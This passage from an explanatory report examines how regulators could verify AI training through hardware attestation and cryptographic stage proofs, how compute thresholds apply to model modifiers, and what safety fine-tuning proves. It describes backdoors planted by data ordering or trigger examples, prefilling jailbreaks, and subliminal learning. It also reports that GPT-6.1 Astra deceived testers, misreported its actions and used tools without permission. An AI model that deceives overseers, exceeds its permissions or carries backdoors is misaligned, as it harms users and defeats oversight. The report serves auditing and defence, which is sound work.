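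*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a research system from Intel Labs, replaces some of the trust in the company training the model with trust in hardware. It runs each stage inside a trusted execution environment, which hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record of the software and settings. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, and a public log stores all the records in a form that makes later changes detectable. In tests that fine-tuned the small language model BERT and a model for ranking search results, this added less than 8 percent to the training time.

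That overhead is tiny compared with that of a cryptographic proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker and whoever runs the log. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that extract secrets through side effects such as timing. This is a serious limitation if the audited company owns the data centre, because it has physical access to the chips. They also say integrating graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, remains difficult.

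| Record | What the auditor can confirm | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the one somebody hashed | The source of the hash |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed the file | That nobody stole the key |
| Signed training record | The signer claims a certain process made the file | The signer's honesty |
| Atlas | A protected machine ran certain software and produced the file | The hardware and the log |
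| Joined stage proofs | The stated recipes lead from one committed model to another | The proof software and a hard mathematical problem |

A company could combine these methods, for example by proving its two training stages and asking an independent inspector to check the merge and the quantisation. The inspector would need brief access to the weights and the random numbers behind C₁, C_A, C₂ and C₃. It could then confirm the commitments, repeat both steps on ordinary hardware, and sign the result. The regulator would have to trust the inspector for those steps, but not for the training.

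## Can such proofs show how much compute a modifier used?

Several laws impose duties on a developer once the compute behind a model passes a set amount. A company that modifies someone else's model may therefore want to prove that it stayed below that amount. A procedure proof gives a FLOP count for the stated run, but it can't show that the company did no other work.

### The European one-third rule

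The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

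Some modifiers can neither know nor estimate the original figure. For them, the Commission substitutes a fixed number, which depends on the base model:

- If the base model counts as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, the line is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²².

A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and training data. If the base model has systemic risk, the modifier's duties also include assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and notifying the Commission within two weeks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

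The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The European Commission repeats the one-third rule in its *General FAQ* and expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold. The rule applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. If the provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old.

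### How much training reaches the line

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Fine-tuning a model with LoRA takes about 4N FLOP per token, where N is the model's number of parameters.

> One third of the original compute: 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP
>
> LoRA, per token: 4 × 405 billion = 1.62 × 10¹² FLOP
>
> Tokens needed to reach the line: about 7.8 trillion

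Full fine-tuning takes 6N per token and reaches the threshold after 5.2 trillion tokens. Model size cancels out, so for any base model trained at 6N per token, LoRA reaches the threshold after half as many tokens as the original training used, and full fine-tuning reaches it after a third as many.

The LoRA stage of 100 million tokens from the earlier example would take 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP on this model, or 1/78,000 of the threshold. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and that training achieves half of that. At that speed, reaching the threshold takes 7.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

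The fallback values are much easier to reach:

| Base model | Line (FLOP) | LoRA tokens | Full fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, compute known | 1.27 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 trillion | 5.2 trillion |
| 405 billion parameters, systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 70 billion parameters, no systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 119 billion | 79 billion |

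In the last row, the modifier would need only about 19,000 H100-hours, or $37,000. If the 70-billion-parameter model had taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of that would be 50 times the fallback. A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute, and it can often do so by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six.

When the original compute is known, ordinary instruction tuning, safety fine-tuning and LoRA fall well below the threshold. Continued pre-training could cross it, but only on a very large scale. DeepSeek-V3.2's continued pre-training used about 6 percent as many tokens as V3's pre-training, and an outside modifier would have needed five times that many to reach the threshold.

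Reinforcement learning is more likely to bring a modifier to the line. If each generated token takes 2N FLOP to write and 6N to train on, a modifier of the 405-billion-parameter model would reach the line after 3.9 trillion tokens. The run of 8 billion tokens in the earlier example would use about 1/490 of that compute. But by Cursor's figure for Composer 2.5, its modifications took 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot used on the base model. That is 17 times the line, or about 7 times after the earlier correction for idle processors. Cursor may not have counted compute the way the Commission does, but a different method probably wouldn't bring the total below the line. The Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications might meet its criterion at the time, and that the number could grow.

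### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of *frontier models*, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California adds up the compute from initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has almost the same definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the Illinois law in July 2026. That law and New York's, as amended in March 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027.

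These laws don't compare a modification with the original model. A company that added 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B would reach the European threshold, but the model's total training compute would be 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the American threshold.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training can push a model over the threshold even if pre-training didn't. This is straightforward when one company does both, but less clear when two companies split the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. The result, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, seems to be a frontier model. But New York defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute to train the model. Neither company used that much, so on a plain reading neither is covered. The Illinois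 bill applies to whoever trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". That could more easily include the second company, since the specifications count the original run.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them. Covered companies must also publish a new transparency report whenever they release a "substantially modified" frontier model. The law gives no compute figure for this test, and large developers must describe their own criteria for deciding when a change is substantial.

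### Proved work and total work

A procedure proof shows that a certain amount of work is enough to get from one checkpoint to another. But to apply a threshold, a regulator needs an upper limit on all the work that counts toward it.

Suppose two companies start from the same base model and train on the same texts with the same recipe. The first bought the texts from a publisher, while the second generated trillions of tokens with a large model and selected the best. Both have the same W₀, D and W₁, so the same proof would be valid for both, and the regulator could not use it to determine which company had used more compute.

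The proof comes closer to giving a lower limit. A company can't normally produce it without carrying out the stated run, although it may save some work, such as by reusing stored activations. If the stated run alone exceeded the threshold, a valid proof would be strong evidence that the company had crossed it. But nobody could make such a proof with current software. At VeriLoRA's speed on OPT 13B, proving 7.8 trillion tokens in texts of 2,000 tokens each would take about 30,000 years on one A100, and the 405-billion-parameter model is 31 times larger than OPT 13B.

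### Which hidden work counts

Some of the work outside a proof doesn't matter legally. If a model doesn't have systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating its weights. For a model with systemic risk, it in principle counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

| Work | In a proof of the final stage? | In the EU count for a systemic-risk model? |
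|---|---|---|
| The stated fine-tuning run | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | No |
| Training a reward model | No | No |
| Training another model whose weights go into this one | No | Yes |

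A proof can mislead a regulator most easily when the modifier trains on synthetic data. Suppose a modifier uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 14 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth and fine-tunes all the weights on that tenth. Generation takes 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters.

> Generating 14 trillion tokens: 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP
>
> Training on 1.4 trillion tokens: 0.34 × 10²⁵ FLOP
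>
> Total: 1.47 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is 16 percent over the threshold, but a proof of the training run would show compute equal to only 27 percent of it. The Commission's guidelines cover almost exactly this case. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. A proof of inference could show how the company generated the texts it kept, but not how many it threw away.

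Failed runs are harder to classify. Suppose the company fine-tunes the model ten times, at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and releases the best result. It has used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but it can provide a proof for the released run alone, which used a tenth of that. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through what people learn from it, which would cover most failed experiments. But choosing the best of ten finished models looks a lot like choosing the best ten of 100 samples. The guidelines don't directly address that case, so the company and the regulator could reasonably disagree about it.

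With distillation, the company can keep most of its compute out of both the proof and the legal count. Suppose it spends 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP training a private teacher from Llama 3.1 405B. The teacher then generates 100 billion tokens, and the company trains a fresh copy of Llama on them. Generating the tokens and training the copy take 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP together, 2.6 percent of the threshold. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training, even if the teacher and the student are the same model. A short second run won't always transfer everything the teacher learned, but the adapters that imitated reasoning models after training on 100 problems show that it sometimes can.

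The regulator might argue that the teacher itself makes the company a provider. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it offers to others. It is unclear whether generating training data is such a process. According to Cooley, New York's original law had a separate provision for knowledge distillation, but the legislature removed it in the 2026 amendment. The remaining definitions in New York and Illinois don't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

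Merging has the opposite effect. A modifier could average Llama with a variant that someone else had trained further using 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The averaging would take only about a trillion operations, but the Commission includes the compute used to train weights that a developer combines into a model. If it applies this rule to modifications as well, the modifier could cross the one-third line without doing any training. Joined stage proofs would let the regulator follow the variant's record and add up the compute of its stages.

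### A running compute counter

In their design for proving pre-training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include a counter that adds up compute as training proceeds. Before the run, the company commits to its data, its starting weights, a private description of one training step, and a public maximum for total FLOP. The proof of each step then carries a running total:

> F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

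The proof program calculates F_step from the private description, so the company can't enter a smaller number. The auditor learns the total but not the model's architecture. Each step's proof needs one extra addition and one extra comparison, which is negligible next to the matrix multiplications.

Suppose a modifier of Llama 3.1 405B commits to a maximum of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains every weight on batches of 16 million tokens. Each step takes 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

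```
after step 1:          0.000004 × 10²⁵
after step 2:          0.000008 × 10²⁵
after step 308,641:    just under 1.2 × 10²⁵
step 308,642:          over the maximum, so no valid proof exists
```

For the American laws, the counter would start at the base model's total instead of zero. If it started at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and the maximum were 10²⁶, the modifier could do full fine-tuning on about 25 trillion tokens. The auditor would need to trust that starting value or have a proof of it from the original developer.

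The counter limits the work in one declared series of steps, but the company could run a second series elsewhere without declaring it. It could also invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place, since it produces all of them itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an independent record of what the hardware did.

Large training runs use many servers, which exchange gradients and weights over a network. In the stronger version of the design, the auditor installs a passive device on the network cables that copies and hashes the traffic. When the auditor challenges a step, the company has to prove that the committed calculation would produce exactly the recorded traffic. The auditor could also look for traffic that no declared step explains. In the weaker version, network cards with signed firmware record the traffic. Companies could use this on existing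 clusters, but the auditor would have to trust the firmware and the cards' supply chain.

### What the network record misses

The recording devices capture traffic between servers but not between the processors inside one server. This matters little for training, because a server with eight H100s running at half its peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP a year and would need a century to reach the one-third threshold for Llama 3.1 405B.

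Generating synthetic data is different because servers can do it independently, sending only finished text over the network. With its weights rounded to eight bits, the model takes up 405 GB, so it fits on one server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory. A hundred such servers could together reach the line in about a year, or longer at the lower speeds typical of generation. An auditor could catch this by asking what every server was doing, but the proofs of the training steps wouldn't show it.

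The auditor also has to know which clusters to watch. A company could rent processors in another country and bring back only the texts or a trained teacher model. To use the counter to limit all of a company's work, the regulator would need an inventory of every chip the company owns or rents, and a way to check that the inventory is complete.

The design currently covers only the pre-training of dense models, not reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, the predecessor of the model that Cursor modified. Cursor, the only modifier whose published figures put it well past the European threshold, would therefore fall outside the design for both reasons. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that covering these cases wouldn't require a new architecture. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years and would add 2 to 10 percent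 to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

### Company reports and cloud bills

For now, regulators depend mainly on what companies report. A company that notifies the Commission has to state its compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how it estimated it. It can multiply the number of processors by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, or multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six.

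The two methods can give different results. The formula overstates LoRA's compute by half. A calculation based on processor use can also be too high, because developers often recompute activations to save memory. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the work from 6N to 8N, and the Commission doesn't count the extra work.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. A modifier that reports 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have used 1.4 × 10²⁵ and crossed the line for Llama 3.1 405B while reporting in good faith. A modifier that believes it is below the line doesn't have to notify anyone, so the Commission may not see its estimate unless it asks. If it asks, a stage proof could confirm the part of the estimate that concerns the stated run.

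A cloud provider's records can set an upper limit on the compute a modifier used, which a proof can't do. Suppose a modifier's bill shows one million H100-hours. Running at peak speed the whole time, the processors would perform 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and at most twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, so the company couldn't have reached 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP on that account. The regulator would learn this without seeing any data or weights and without knowing how many runs failed.

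The limit holds only for the accounts the regulator knows about, and the company may have others or own hardware. The bill also doesn't separate training from serving users. A company with a popular chatbot could easily rent enough processors to exceed the threshold without training anything, and it would need job logs or similar records to show what the processors were doing.

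## What does proof of safety fine-tuning tell an auditor about behaviour?

Neither the compute spent on a safety stage nor a valid proof of the stage tells a regulator whether it worked. Suppose the company trains the four-weight model with a learning rate of 0.000001 instead of 0.1. The largest entry in the gradient is 4, so no weight should move by more than 0.000004. In a fixed-point format whose neighbouring values are 0.00006 apart, every change rounds to zero and W₁ equals W₀. The proof is still valid, because the company ran the recipe it stated. The regulator can't tell from the commitments that the weights are unchanged, because C₁ uses a new random number and looks unrelated to C₀.

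An auditor would notice that learning rate because the recipe is public, but wouldn't notice secret data that had the same effect. If the target in the toy example were (4, 6), which the base model already outputs, the error would be zero and training wouldn't change the model at any learning rate. A language model that already refuses obvious requests would likewise learn little from a thousand more examples of its own refusals.

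To conclude that the model behaves safely, the auditor needs two premises:

> 1. The company ran recipe R on data D, starting from W₀, and obtained W₁.
>
> 2. Models made with this recipe, this kind of data and this kind of base model usually behave safely.

The proof establishes the first premise with near certainty, but only tests on actual models can support the second. Even if 95 percent of such models are safe, the company may be able to steer its run towards the other 5 percent.

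### The company's remaining choices

| Choice | What the company could do | How an auditor could fix it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use examples that teach nothing, or something else | Supply some of the data, or require proofs of its content and origin |
| Order | Repeat some examples and leave out others | Derive the order from the seed, with every example exactly once per pass |
| Seed | Try many and keep a favourite | Draw the seed after the company commits to the data and recipe |
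| Learning rate | Make it too small to matter, or large enough to damage earlier training | Prescribe a value, or a range that worked on similar models |
| Stopping point | Stop before the training takes effect | Fix the number of steps, or a stopping rule based on the auditor's own test |
| Released run | Do several runs and release the one it prefers | Register each run before it starts and require the release of the first |

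Honest developers need some of this freedom, because they rarely find good settings on the first try. A workable compromise would let the company experiment freely and then do one registered run under fixed rules. If that run fails for an innocent reason, the company can register another, and the auditor can see how many it has registered.

### How the order of the data can change a model

The order of the training examples matters because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at 0, and two examples, one pulling the weight towards 0 and the other towards 1. If each step moves the weight halfway to its target, the weight ends at 0.5 when the 0 example comes first and at 0.25 when the 1 example comes first.

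Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues used this effect against small neural networks in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). One of their image classifiers normally reached 90.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Rearranging whole batches cut its accuracy to between 78 and 80 percent. Sorting individual pictures into batches by how badly a second model classified them cut it to between 26 and 31 percent. On a news classifier, rearranging whole batches had almost no effect.

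Those two attacks only made the models worse. To plant a backdoor, the team also had to choose which pictures the model saw. They put a trigger pattern on some pictures and calculated the gradient that would teach the model to give them a chosen wrong label. They then searched 300 random batches of ordinary pictures for the one with the most similar gradient, and trained on that batch instead. After a few such batches, the model gave the chosen label to 91 percent of test pictures with a flag-like trigger, compared with 11 percent after normal training. The success rate varied widely between chosen labels, and was only 34 percent for a simpler trigger of nine white lines. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

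An auditor who inspected this dataset would find no altered pictures or false labels. But the attack repeats some pictures and omits others, so a rule that the company must use every example exactly once per pass would block it. The secret-order mode of Akgül and colleagues allows repeats, so it wouldn't block the attack.

A company with a secret dataset doesn't need this trick, because it can add examples that contain the trigger. The attack becomes relevant when the auditor has supplied or read the data. It's unclear how well it would work on a large language model during a short safety stage. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Developers could do this by using a seed drawn by the auditor.

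### Refusals that are only a few words deep

An honest run of a standard recipe can also leave a model much less safe than its refusal score suggests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their safety-trained versions and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96 percent of its answers to 330 harmful requests. Its base model gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests. Forcing the base model's answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that to 2 percent, because the model had learned in pre-training how a refusal normally continues.

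A simple calculation shows why this matters. Say a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5, and once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.9. Shallow safety training lowers only the first number:

> Before safety training: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
>
> After safety training: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009
>
> If somebody else writes the opening: 0.9

Anyone who runs an open model can write the opening of its answer, and some commercial services have offered this as a feature. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42 percent of cases. With the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57 percent.

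Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data and rewards. The example answers people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

They then trained the chat model further on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training samples, the refusal came only after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, when an answer already began with 40 harmful tokens, the model continued it harmfully 4.5 percent of the time, down from 57 percent. Attacks that search for a string of characters to append to the request still worked in 18 percent of cases on the same benchmark, down from 37 percent. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training.

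A company could describe either kind of dataset as "harmful requests with refusals" and use it with the same public recipe. To tell them apart, an auditor would need a further proof about D, such as proof of the share of examples in which the refusal follows a harmful opening.

Other teams have since tried to deepen safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged curriculum, which presents the training in a planned order. The curriculum roughly tripled the total on the paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses harmful text, and raised the average between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer from 3.3 to 9.0. An auditor who required a random order would rule out this method, so the recipe must also be able to specify a curriculum.

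*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a safeguard that doesn't change the model's weights. It inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into an unfinished answer, because the model's internal state at those markers shows much more clearly whether the text is harmful. A training proof can't cover this safeguard because it works while the model is answering, so the company would have to declare it along with its filters and system prompt.

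The weakness isn't limited to Llama 2. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers 32 models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the commercial models, it again found a safety risk in features that let users write the start of a response. The study also warns that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken a model's safety training, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a later stage preserves the effects of an earlier one.

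### The same recipe on a different base model

The second premise relies on tests of other models made with the same recipe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how well the results of such tests carry over from one model to another. They started from 75 one-billion-parameter base models, made from 25 pre-training datasets with three random seeds per dataset. They made two safety-trained models from each base model, changing only the order of the post-training examples. All 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Jailbreak prompts wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the safety training. The team then compared how often each prompt worked on different models.

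| What differs between the two models | Correlation between their results |
|---|---|
| Order of the post-training examples | 0.984 |
| Pre-training seed | 0.811 |
| Pre-training seed and pre-training data | 0.779 |

Among pairs of models fine-tuned from the same base, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67 percent of cases. The figure was only 27 percent when the models' bases had the same pre-training data but different seeds. So the prompts that defeat a laboratory's recipe on one base model are a much poorer guide to which prompts will defeat it on another base, even one made from the same data.

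This is good news for stage proofs, because a stage proof fixes the base model exactly. If the base is open, the auditor could apply the stated recipe to it, test the resulting model thoroughly, and expect many of its findings to hold for the company's secret model. That expectation is weaker than the 0.984 suggests, because the twins learned from the same examples and the auditor would have to use its own. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other public safety data and found about the same difference between base models. But this doesn't show how closely a model trained on one safety dataset resembles a model trained on the other.

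The high correlation can also help the company. If the auditor draws the seed late, the company can no longer pick a lucky run, but it can still do a private trial run with its own seed. The trial would reveal almost exactly which prompts will defeat the registered model.

Chang and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variation in models' overall failure rate to the pre-training data, 32 percent to the particular base model and 19 percent to the post-training seed. These estimates are rough (the first could be anywhere from 12 to 70 percent), but the seed's share is large enough to make choosing between runs worthwhile. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives an example from ordinary instruction tuning, where safety wasn't the aim. In the most extreme case, models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds had harmfulness scores from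 0.73 to 0.82.

A base model's earlier training can also have effects that a standard test misses. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares small models that received safety training directly with models that had earlier exposure to dangerous material. Attacks succeeded against both groups in under 0.5 percent of cases. After 200 harmful examples, the rate rose to 18.5 percent for the first group and 25.4 percent for the second. A stage proof that starts after the exposure would look the same for both groups.

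The recipe can still matter. Chang and colleagues used the same kind of safety post-training on every model, so their main comparison can't show what a different procedure would do. *aiXamine* (2026) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B that different developers fine-tuned with different distillation methods. These versions often differed more in their safety results than models from separate families did. The same method can also suit one model better than another. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), some larger and more capable teacher models were worse at passing on safe behaviour to particular students.

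The second premise is therefore strongest when the auditor has tested the same recipe on the same base model with similar data, and weak when the only evidence is that the recipe worked on somebody else's model. The evidence on random seeds also comes from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than commercial ones.

### Training data that looks harmless

Reading every training example may not be enough either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. A teacher model was told to love cats and then continued lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining answers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The original experiments found this reliably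 with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also with the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

The four-weight model can show how training on one subject may affect another. Let the teacher be the base model with its lower-right weight raised from 3 to 8, and let the student start from the unchanged base. The training input is (1, 2), for which the teacher outputs (4, 16) and the student (4, 6). One step with learning rate 0.1 gives

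```
student before:       student after:        teacher:
| 2  1 |              | 2  1 |              | 2  1 |
| 0  3 |              | 1  5 |              | 0  8 |
```

On the input (0, 1), which wasn't in the training data, the student's second output has moved from 3 to 5, closer to the teacher's 8. The training example looks like any other pair of numbers, but training on it gave the student part of the teacher's change. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

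Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens in real language models. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the LoRA rank and the system prompt. The effect was strongest at rank 8 when the teacher loved cats and at rank 64 when it loved eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In another test, they trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 1 percent under Qwen's usual one. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA.

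*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contradicts part of this. Nief and colleagues produced the effect in a model with 160 million parameters while training all the weights with plain gradient descent. They also found it between models that differed in starting weights, pre-training data, size or architecture. An auditor therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning, or on an unrelated teacher, to prevent it. But the experiments tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so they don't show whether a company could pass on a willingness to answer dangerous requests in the same way.

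Current provers for large language models cover LoRA, the kind of training in which both sides agree that the effect can occur. A proof that D contains only permitted text wouldn't rule out the effect. A strict limit on the update's rank wouldn't either, because at ranks below 64 a single rank-one part of the adapter was enough to produce most of it. The auditor would do better to ask which model generated each example and require that model's own record. The auditor should also control the seed used to generate the data, which Nief and colleagues found mattered much more than the training seed. Otherwise, a company could generate several sets of numbers and keep the one that worked best.

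### What a stage proof can exclude

A stage proof can still expose some frauds that a behaviour test might miss. A company could skip safety training and have its software start every answer to a suspicious request with "I apologize, but I cannot". Going by the experiment with the Llama base model, only about 2 percent of the answers would be harmful, and a regulator who tested the service through its chat window might well be satisfied. But the company couldn't produce a proof of the safety stage it had skipped. It could run the stage and deploy the base model anyway, but a proof that links the service to the stage's final weights would expose that.

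Such a link also exposes undeclared training after the safety stage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 88 percent in six steps. After passing a test, a company could do this in minutes, but the new weights would no longer match the commitment, however small the edit or its effect on the tests. In another experiment, the team trained the open model Gemma to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.8 to 2.0 percent without the trigger, too small a change for most tests to detect, but reached 82 percent with it.

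To guard against changes made after the test, the auditor only needs a commitment to the tested model and a proof that the service uses it. The stage proof adds protection against earlier changes. If the company had trained Gemma on the trigger examples just before the test, the committed model would already contain the backdoor. A stage proof would rule out that extra training between W₀ and W₁. But the company could put the same examples into D and declare all of it as safety fine-tuning, so this protection depends on how well the auditor controls the data.

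Third, a stage proof lets the auditor use earlier tests of the same recipe, but only to the limited extent that the jailbreak experiments support. Without the proof, the auditor wouldn't know whether those tests involved the same recipe or the same base model.

### Proving a test result instead

When developers decide whether to release a model, they rely on tests of what it does. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, and used external tools when that was unsafe. It had also become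 less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. Neither account describes how OpenAI trained the model, but a proof that every training stage had followed its recipe wouldn't have shown whether the model behaved in these ways.

A company can also prove test results without revealing its weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this. The company publishes a hash of its weights, runs the model on a set of test questions, and proves that each answer came from the model with that hash. It can bundle the proofs so that anyone can calculate the score, or make a further proof of the score alone and keep the answers secret. A user who doubts an answer from the live service can challenge the company to prove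 that the same weights produced it. The company can make this proof after replying to the user, so the service doesn't slow down.

In 2024 this was practical only for tiny models. Proving a single token of output from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, proving one token for each of 330 harmful requests would have taken more than ten days.

Newer systems are much faster. Liang and colleagues, who certify test scores rather than training, report that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token text takes 131 seconds. A thousand such texts would take a day and a half at that rate. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve could prove one answer to each of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts in about five hours, if each prompt and its answer totalled 600 tokens. Proving the 1,000-step training stage in the earlier example would take 46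 days. The models and processors differ, but proving a test clearly takes far less work than proving the training.

The company should commit to its weights before it sees the test questions, as in the protocol of Liang and colleagues. In that protocol, the auditor also sets the range of acceptable scores in advance.

The company and auditor also have to agree on what to measure, because a certificate of the result is, as South and colleagues put it, "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The safety check that Liang and colleagues suggest can measure how probable a model finds given refusals. Since safety training may affect only the first few tokens of an answer, the auditor should include texts in which the refusal comes after 5, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. FlashProve's strict mode covers only the model's most likely answer, so it could miss harmful answers that appear under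 other sampling settings. In tests by Qi and colleagues, varying only those settings got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat for 55 percent of requests. Somebody also has to judge the answers, and if the company keeps the answers secret, it must prove the judging program's verdicts too.

### Combining the two proofs

The company could prove the safety stage and also prove a test result for the checkpoints before and after it, using the same commitments C₀ and C₁ in all the proofs. Liang and colleagues already allow for a comparison with an earlier committed checkpoint. If the stage were the extra training that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after a harmful opening, the test proofs would show that harmful continuations fell from 57 to 4.5 percent. The stage proof would show that the stated recipe, applied to the committed data, produced the entire change in the weights. The regulator would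 then know that the declared training caused the improvement, which it couldn't conclude from either kind of proof alone.

| Problem | Stage proof alone | Proved test result alone |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped the safety stage | Detects it | Misses it if the model passes for another reason |
| The stage had no useful effect | Misses it | Detects it if the test measures that effect |
| The company trained the model further before the test | Detects it, unless the extra examples are in D | Detects it only if the test reveals the effect |
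| The company deploys a different model | Needs a link to the service | Needs a link to the service |
| The model misbehaves in situations nobody tested | Some evidence, if the same recipe did well on the same base | No direct evidence |

If the regulator draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large collection and the model fails on none of them, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the model's failure rate on that collection is below 0.1 percent. But an attacker won't choose prompts at random, and a backdoor already in the base model could survive the proved fine-tuning stage and never appear in the test.

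## Can hidden behaviour in the base model survive a proved safety stage?

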